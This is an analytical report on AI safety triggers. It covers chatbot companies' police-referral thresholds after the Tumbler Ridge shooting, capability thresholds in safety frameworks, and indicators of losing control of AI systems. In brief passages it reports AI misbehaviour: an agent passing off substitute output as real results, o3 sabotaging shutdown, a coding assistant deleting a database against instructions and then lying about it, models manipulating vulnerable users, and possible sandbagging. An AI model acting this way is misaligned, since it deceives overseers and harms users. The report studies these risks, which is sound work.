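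O'Leary's assurance also applied only to an account "discovered today". OpenAI had already discovered this account and could have reviewed it again when the criteria changed. A company that lowers its threshold for referrals should apply the new threshold to recent bans as well as new flags. Otherwise it will overlook people it has already banned who meet the new threshold.

### Reasons for a high bar

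Most people who write about violence to a chatbot are not going to hurt anyone, so even careful reviewers would refer many innocent people to the police for each person planning violence, as in the earlier worked example. Police could visit the home of a teenager who wrote something alarming during a bad week. BetaKit reported OpenAI's view that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and intrude on their privacy.

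Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw little difference between an email service and a chatbot. He thought OpenAI's high standard "sounds quite reasonable". The comparison is weak in one respect, because OpenAI already scans conversations for violence and has people read some of them, so much of the intrusion has happened before anyone considers a referral. But a referral adds to the harm, since the police have powers over a person that a software company doesn't.

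Police capacity is another reason for caution. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that much of the information on platforms like ChatGPT could suggest harm, including messages from people with mental health problems, and that police often lack the expertise to evaluate it. If users stopped confiding in chatbots for fear of being reported, some would lose a useful outlet, and the company would no longer have the evidence it needs to identify dangerous users.

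US law may also encourage companies to wait for an emergency. The Stored Communications Act restricts online services from disclosing the contents of users' messages, but makes an exception when a service believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. How far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled, but a cautious company might still adopt the emergency standard for its own reports to the police.

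### The case against letting companies decide

After meeting OpenAI executives in February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wrote that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them. He called for a national minimum for every company.

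Eby's argument about consequences is the stronger part of his case. A company that reports a user by mistake may lose a customer and some of its reputation for privacy. If it fails to report an attacker, most of the harm falls on people who have never used its product. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore set the bar for referrals too high, even if it estimated the danger accurately.

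Geist also wanted companies to be more open about their standards, and thought legislation might be needed if they refused or if their standards fell short. He and Eby therefore disagreed mainly about what to do first. Publishing the standards is the less risky first step, because a government that doesn't know how many cases companies see would have to guess where to set a legal minimum.

### Would a referral have helped?

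British Columbia's lawsuit claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) already knew Van Rootselaar before the shooting, so the main issue is whether a report from OpenAI would have changed what they did.

The referral could have helped. Canadian police can ask a judge to ban someone from possessing guns on safety grounds, without charging them with a crime. Fantasies about mass killings would be relevant to such a request even if they named no school. The referral could also have helped police make sense of older, vaguer concerns, much as the Phoenix memo might have changed how the FBI's lawyers saw the Moussaoui case.

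On the other hand, officers had already had opportunities to intervene, and they might not have acted on another report. OpenAI has argued that the case involves British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. It was arguing for the trial to be held in the province, but the list also shows how many other institutions were in a position to prevent the attack.

The worked example assumed that a referral averts 30% of the expected harm. For a person the police already know, the true share could be higher or lower, depending on what information the police lacked. The published facts don't show whether it was higher or lower in this case. It is reasonable to conclude that a referral in June 2025 would have had some chance of preventing the attack, and that OpenAI gave up that chance by applying a standard it has since abandoned.

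The ban may also have made later detection harder. Van Rootselaar knew from it that someone had noticed her, and she then learned how to avoid detection. A company that bans a user for violence but tells nobody else can lose track of that person when it is most concerned about them.

### Steps short of calling the police

OpenAI has since added measures that fall between a ban and a referral. From July 2026, parents with linked accounts receive an alert if the company deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). On 30 October, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seemed to be fixating on violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. It was also planning to alert parents to these pauses.

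A parent may know whether a teenager has access to a gun or is writing a horror story, and telling a parent usually does less harm than telling the police. But CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites research by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all. That research covered conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, so alerts about violence might work better or worse. An alert also doesn't help if the parent is a likely victim, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

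### What more than 200 referrals can show

In the same October post, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter and no way for outsiders to check the number. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference, but these may not be typical because the company could choose which cases to cite.

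OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. Reviewers can often identify such material from the file itself, while a violent message may be a threat, a joke or a short story. The gap between the number of these reports and the number of police referrals therefore doesn't show that OpenAI refers too few violent users. Governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for data over the same six months. Police cannot ask about a user they have no reason to suspect, so in many cases the company has to contact them first.

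Outsiders would need to know what happened after each referral to judge the rule. Police could record whether they found the person, whether there was a real plan or access to weapons, and whether the referral led to treatment, a charge or nothing. They could also record any harm the referral caused, such as the arrest of someone who turned out to be harmless. Even with these records, a referral that prevented an attack could look like a false alarm.

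The cases that OpenAI does not refer matter as much as those it does. In this invented example, police find a serious threat in 10 of 200 referrals, or 5%. OpenAI bans another 2,000 users for violence who fall just below the threshold for referral. A random check of 400 of them finds that 4 went on to commit serious violence, which suggests about 20 in the whole group, or 1%. If OpenAI were considering lowering its threshold to include this group, the relevant figure would be 1%, because the 5% describes only people it already refers.

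Checking those 400 people would require matching their names against police records, which is intrusive for users the company had decided not to report. An independent statistics office could do the matching and publish only the totals. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and has promised to include relevant data and anonymised examples.

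### The therapist's duty to protect

Courts faced a similar problem in the 1970s with psychotherapists, who also hear violent thoughts in confidence. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

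In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police. A dissenting judge warned that patients would stop speaking openly, so fewer dangerous people would get treatment. Defenders of chatbot privacy now make much the same argument.

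Many US states apply the duty only when there is an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one, and did so soon after his release. California's Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to the neighbourhood would have done little good. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. But Colorado's law also covers people identifiable by their connection to a particular place, which could include a school, and Washington's Supreme Court has extended the duty to foreseeable victims.

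The condition makes sense when the protective action is a warning to the victim, because someone has to receive it. It makes less sense for a police referral, which mainly requires a suspect officers can find. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada adopted a broader test for when a professional may break confidentiality. Its factors are whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be serious, and whether the danger is imminent. The court explained that imminence requires a sense of urgency, but that the violence may still be some time away.

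| Rule | Who must be at risk | How soon | Reporting or protecting is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Other people, with signs of planning | Imminent | The company's choice |
| OpenAI, after the change | Other people, with no target needed | Imminent, with no date needed | The company's choice |
| California therapists | An identifiable victim | Not specified | A duty |
| *Smith v. Jones* | An identifiable person or group | Urgent | Permitted |

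Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at Tumbler Ridge, has argued that OpenAI had a therapist's duty to protect others. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. They have a point, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while an OpenAI reviewer reads messages from a stranger. Even if a court accepted Stacey's argument, the victim condition could defeat his claim, since OpenAI maintains that no message mentioned the school. The therapist's rule would then require more detail than OpenAI's current policy does.

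### Other companies' rules

The published rules of other AI developers are less detailed. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosures that the company considers necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Neither rule mentions imminence, so both allow earlier reports than OpenAI's wording suggests. But they only permit reports and don't specify what evidence should lead to one, so an outsider couldn't predict what either company would have done with Van Rootselaar's account.

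Anthropic's report to governments about the chikungunya platform shows that a company can share its findings without claiming an attack is near. But a report to local police about one troubled person would have much more immediate consequences for that person.

### Lawsuits and proposed laws

By November 2026 OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge in a federal court in San Francisco. Altman had publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, but the company denies that it had a legal duty to alert them. On 18 November its lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the claims. They argued, Infobae reported, that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, and that the law on defective products does not apply to ChatGPT because it is an online service.

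OpenAI also wants any trial to take place in British Columbia. The province replied that the most important evidence, including the chat logs and internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear that dispute on 17 December, along with a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the sealed records. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that its release could harm the RCMP's investigation. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over information about Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

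The province may drop its own lawsuit. Its government lost an election in the autumn, and the outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming premier to continue the case, as Head Topics' *BC Attorney General Condemns ChatGPT Role in Tumbler Ridge Tragedy* reported.

A ruling against OpenAI could change companies' behaviour faster than a new law, but it could also lead them to report too many users. If a company had to pay for attacks it failed to report but not for mistaken referrals, its safest course would be to report almost everyone it bans for violence. Courts or legislators could reduce that incentive by holding a company liable only when it ignored its own published rule or when any reasonable reviewer would have reported the user.

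Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A crisis protocol could range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out.

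In September, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law. A law that only made the "credible and imminent" standard compulsory would not have required a report in June 2025 if a court read those words as OpenAI did then.

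## Triggers based on what a model can do, not on observed misuse

A police referral depends on a user having written something alarming, but AI companies also have triggers that don't depend on suspecting a particular user. They test what a new model can do, and if it might help someone cause a catastrophe, they add safeguards for everyone who uses it.

A test of the model doesn't depend on an attacker making a mistake. The company can run it before release, which matters most if it plans to publish the weights. It can also repeat the test on each new model and compare the scores, whereas nobody knows how many attackers there are. But safeguards triggered by such a test also restrict millions of people who have done nothing suspicious, so the burden on each person has to be small.

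Companies publish these triggers in documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A company can add safeguards when tests show that a model is dangerous, or whenever tests fail to show that it is safe. The choice matters when the results are unclear, because the first rule requires whoever wants the safeguards to prove danger, while the second requires whoever wants to release the model without them to prove safety.

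According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy in 2025 required stronger protections for a model if it had reached a danger threshold, or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below one.

In a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the plans average scores of 25% and 63%, so the group with Claude scored 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had concluded from its analysis that an increase of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that 5 times would mean significant extra risk.

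The result was therefore only just within the acceptable range, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both averages were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 6.3. A rule requiring proof of danger would have let Anthropic release the model with its existing protections. Its actual rule led to a precautionary activation, in which the company added safeguards because it decided that it could not rule out the danger.

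The two rules also give companies different incentives to test. A company that has to act only on proof of danger can avoid acting by running few tests, while one that needs proof of safety has to pay for tests good enough to provide it. Under either rule, the company usually judges its own evidence.

No test can prove that a model is completely harmless, so requiring such proof would put every future model under the heaviest restrictions. Anthropic avoided this by asking only whether a model was far enough below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released with Opus 4, raised scores by a factor of 1.70 and did not need the new safeguards.

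### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

The rest of the evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 72% on another, in the uncertain range. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well below the 27 that would have worried the company. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company was "not sure if we can rule out the risk" that the model could help a novice terrorist.

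Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing its previous model, the company decided to apply these protections to the next one whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to have to fix faults in them. It had also found that judging a model takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold, so a company is most likely to be unsure when it has to decide.

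The new protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), came into force with Opus 4 in May 2025. Classifiers scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch.

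Anthropic described the extra computing required as moderate and admitted that the classifiers would block some legitimate questions. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. The company said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but it was still applying the same biological threshold to its newest models in April 2026.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the company's earlier models had already been close to High, and this one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past the High threshold. If it had only checked whether each model was much more dangerous than the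 last, it might never have found one that was.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But when the agent failed to install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Seven outside experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

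OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and put two automated monitors on all its traffic. The first picks out anything about biology, and the second checks whether an answer is safe to show. On difficult test cases, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but only 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. The share of mistaken flags is probably higher in everyday use, where dangerous requests are much rarer. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses.

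Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). A colleague said releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but left open whether the safeguards could stop misuse while still allowing useful research. OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats the precautionary decision in almost the same words for the company's next main model.

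### Cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level covers models that could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area in February 2026, again as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 11 steps on average and never finished the attack in ten attempts. These results didn't show that the model was dangerous, but they were only weak evidence that it was safe, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI released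 GPT-5.5, which finished the attack in two of ten attempts. Because OpenAI had already taken precautions with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had those weeks to try out its safeguards on a less capable model.

OpenAI monitored how people used GPT-5.3-Codex and offered vetted security professionals fuller access. Much of the burden fell on those professionals, because testing a client's defences can look the same as an attack.

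OpenAI reached its next level about seven months after the first. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version it began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests, which also makes it less useful to people defending networks.

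In Astra's case, OpenAI's later judgement supported the precaution. If OpenAI had waited for that judgement, the stricter controls would have started 25 days later. The biological activations have had no such confirmation. In April 2026, OpenAI still treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, while describing the help the model gave as "modest".

### What the trial with 153 novices can exclude

The biological evidence stays unclear partly because most tests measure answers or written plans. Anthropic argued that quiz scores are not enough, and that tests should compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. But in July 2025 it was the only one of seven leading companies that had reported such a trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and even that trial ended with a written plan. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI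 labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg), the research group Epoch AI questioned how well tests like those behind ASL-3 measure the real danger.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

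The percentages correspond to about four people in the group with AI and five in the group without it. With numbers this small, a rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from an 80% reduction in the success rate to a near tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase, which would have meant about 25 successes with AI instead of four, but it can't rule out a doubling. The researchers would have needed about 640 participants to detect a doubling reliably.

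The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show that the much stronger models of 2026 are safe. It also doesn't cover trained biologists or people who persist for months. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

A company could reasonably cite this trial as a reason to remove its biological safeguards if it requires proof of danger, but would have to keep them if it requires proof of safety. The trial weakens the case for more restrictive measures, such as withholding a model from everyone, because the largest effects now look unlikely for models of that generation. Much less evidence is needed to justify filters that block a narrow range of answers.

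### How early the trigger should fire

A company that waits until a model is dangerous before it starts building safeguards will be late. The trigger has to be below the danger level, and how far below depends on how fast models improve and how long the company takes to notice and respond.

In this invented example, the capability that worries a company doubles every 4 months. The company tests its models every 3 months and needs 2 months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, the model crosses the trigger the day after a test. The company notices 3 months later and finishes its safeguards 2 months after that. During those 5 months, capability doubles 5/4 = 1.25 times, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. To be ready in time, the company has to put the trigger at

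1 / 2^1.25 ≈ 42% of the danger level.

The same calculation with other inputs gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Total delay | Trigger, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 42% |
| Tests every month | 3 months | 59% |
| Safeguards built in advance | 3 months | 59% |
| Safeguards take 6 months | 9 months | 21% |
| Capability doubles every 3 months | 5 months | 31% |

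Building safeguards in advance, as Anthropic did before Opus 4, lets a company set a higher trigger and leave more of its models unrestricted. With a low trigger, if the company happens to test the model just as it reaches 42%, the safeguards will be ready 3 months before anyone needs them, and users will face restrictions for longer than necessary.

The calculation assumes that tests measure capability correctly, but they often understate it. Models on the British cyber range did up to 59% better when testers let them process ten times as much text. If a company's tests understated capability by that much, the company would have to lower its trigger from 42% to about 26%.

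Real capabilities also don't grow smoothly along one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished the 32-step attack in ten attempts. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. A company that counted only complete attacks would have had no warning, but the average number of steps completed had already risen from 11 to 16 between November and February. A trigger at 42% of the 32 steps, or about 13, would have fired with Opus 4.6 and left just enough time to build the safeguards.

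### Attempts to put numbers on thresholds

Most companies define their thresholds with words such as "significant" and "severe" instead of numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* lists a rare exception from Magic, a small AI developer, which would act if a model cut the cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risks but set no threshold.

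The white paper proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the causes of a harm and give each one a probability that depends on the others. Its test case is phishing, which means using fake messages to steal passwords or money. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can run a phishing campaign unaided. They put the chance that losses will double within a year at 40% if it can and 5% if it can't, which makes the overall risk 15.5%. If the model then passes a test that capable models pass four times as often as others, the chance that it is capable rises to 63% and the overall risk to 27%. A company that had set its trigger at 20% would now have to act.

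The advantage is that critics can see and dispute every number. But many of the numbers are expert guesses, and people may trust 27% more than the word "significant", even though both rest on the same guesses.

Anterola and colleagues tried to find minimum thresholds that could apply to every company. They estimated harm by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does. With their figures, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They stress that most of these inputs are their own estimates. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders.

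The proposed cyber trigger fires when a model's rate of finishing the 32-step attack, given a fixed amount of computing, is distinguishable from zero. It doesn't depend on the dollar figure. Two models from April 2026 show why a common rule would help. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and OpenAI's framework required safeguards. Mythos Preview finished six, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any restrictions were up to the company.

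The proposal still requires proof of danger. Its statistical test is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, but one success is always enough to do so, while ten failures always clear the model. Proving safety would require more failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, testers would need 59 failures and no successes.

Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible number for biology. In cybersecurity, researchers can check their estimates against thousands of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to provide much of a check. A biological attacker must also get through several stages, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and existing tests mostly cover the early ones, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. Once a model makes those stages easy, more help with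 them adds little if the attacker still can't do the laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and biological design tools are starting to make the later stages easier too.

Anthropic's trials show how hard such results are to interpret. In tests with experts, Opus 4 improved the scores of laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The decline could be due to chance, because the groups were small, or the model may have detected the test and withheld some help.

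### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new research.

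Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, which a trigger is supposed to prevent.

These grades measure what companies have written down, and a company may act more or less carefully than its document suggests. Nuclear power is also a demanding comparison for an industry that published its first frameworks only a few years ago.

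### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. In February 2026, it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's reason was that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do. It argued that if it stopped and less careful companies carried on, the world would still get dangerous models, and Anthropic would have less influence over how companies build them.

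The news site Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that standards could slip across the whole industry if companies measure their own risk against that of their competitors. Each company could point to another as its reason for continuing. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so a pledge that depends on having one may never apply.

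Anthropic's argument is strongest if its competitors really would carry on while it paused. A pledge that a company would break under pressure also gives the public false reassurance. But even if Anthropic never paused, the old pledge gave it a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time. Voluntary pauses still happen, though outsiders now have less basis for predicting them. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work in the summer of 2026 after incidents involving their own AI agents.

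The new policy also changed the standard of proof. It calls for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly raise the risk of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. The burden of proof is still on the company, but the policy no longer names the tests whose results would count. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower biological threshold. It also said that its higher threshold, read literally, would already cover "many models", and that it would probably revise the wording. Thresholds are meant to limit a company's discretion, but the company keeps much of that discretion if it can reinterpret them after seeing the results.

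### Skilled users and open models

A trigger is of little value if the safeguards it switches on don't work. Rescorla (2026), an internet security engineer, argues in the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that companies can't practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users. He considers safeguards on a company's own servers "modestly effective", but says a skilled person can switch to an open model. He recommends concentrating on reducing the harm from misuse, for example by making networks harder to attack.

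This objection is weaker for the biological triggers, which mostly concern novices. A novice is less able to run and alter a large open model, and would get worse advice from it. The objection is stronger for cybersecurity, because many serious attackers already have the skills Rescorla describes.

Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, are six months to a year behind the best closed models, although some recent ones have come closer on certain tasks. If a safeguard keeps a new capability from attackers for even six months, software companies can use the same model during that time to find and fix flaws in their software. The safeguard's benefit is roughly what defenders achieve before an open model catches up. If they do nothing with the time, or if the safeguard also keeps the model from them, it delays the attacks without making them less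 harmful.

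## Signs that people are losing control of an AI system

Safeguards aimed at users don't help much when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. It can start with an ordinary task that an employee set in good faith, so there may be no malicious user to suspend or report to the police.

Developers look for misuse in users' messages, but signs that they are losing control of an AI system appear in their own test results, activity logs and security alerts. Outsiders may see nothing until the system reaches their computers. A system with enough access might even alter the records of what it had done.

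The decision is easier in one respect, because pausing a test delays the developer's work but doesn't send police to anyone's home. The threshold for pausing should therefore be low. However, the developer bears the delay if it pauses, while other people may bear much of the harm if it continues the test.

### Seven indicators

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied the intelligence agencies' method of listing indicators to this problem. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, proposed seven:

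- **Scheming:** the system pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** it finds people who are easy to influence and exploits them. In one experiment, models learned to target the 2% of users who were vulnerable and behaved normally with everyone else.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs of a test by Palisade Research.
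- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or human help that nobody gave it.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it has learned the wrong goal, which becomes apparent only in a new situation. One game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right kept running right after researchers moved the coin.
- **Drift:** its safe behaviour gradually weakens over months of use and updates.

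Some of these signs are much easier to build into a trigger than others. A system that acquires resources without authorisation makes unusual network connections and permission requests, which monitoring software can record. Scheming is harder to identify because staff have to judge what the system is trying to achieve, and its written reasoning may be incomplete. Tests can also mislead staff. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI behaviour, found that models acted covertly more often when they didn't recognise that they were being tested.

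### Warning levels from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors combined the indicators into a scale:

| Level | What puts a case there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents in several places, two or more indicators in one system, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
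| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and there is large-scale harm |

The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, because above it people can intervene and restore the system to a safe state only through destructive measures.

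Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on which level the world had reached, but their evidence suggests at least level 2 because it includes incidents in real products. In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion.

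This incident is hard to place on the scale. The report calls it isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But it also finds three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), and the assistant concealed real damage, which fits level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether the situation can be reversed. Recovery was possible here, so by that test the incident belongs at level 3 or lower.

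One problem is that the scale combines how serious one case is with how common such cases have become. A company deciding whether to stop a test needs to know how serious the case is, while a government deciding whether to prepare for an emergency is more interested in how common such cases are.

The levels also don't specify what action to take or who must take it, although Verma hoped they would help policymakers see when to pause and intervene. Specific measures were left to later publications. For now the scale only describes danger, and someone else has to turn it into triggers. For example, a developer could require a named manager to pause any run that shows two indicators together until staff have explained both.

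If nobody can safely reverse a level 4 case on this scale, the order to stop has to come at level 3 or earlier, when there may be a worrying pattern but no serious harm.

### Apollo's degrees of loss of control and RAND's missing threshold

Apollo Research worried about the opposite mistake, in which people call every malfunction a loss of control and the public stops listening. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that even the most widely negotiated definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Even an AI system that cheats on a test could meet that definition. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the deleted database.

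To sort this out, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They divided the range of outcomes into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

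The line between the first two is at about $1.4 billion of damage. It comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion for inflation.

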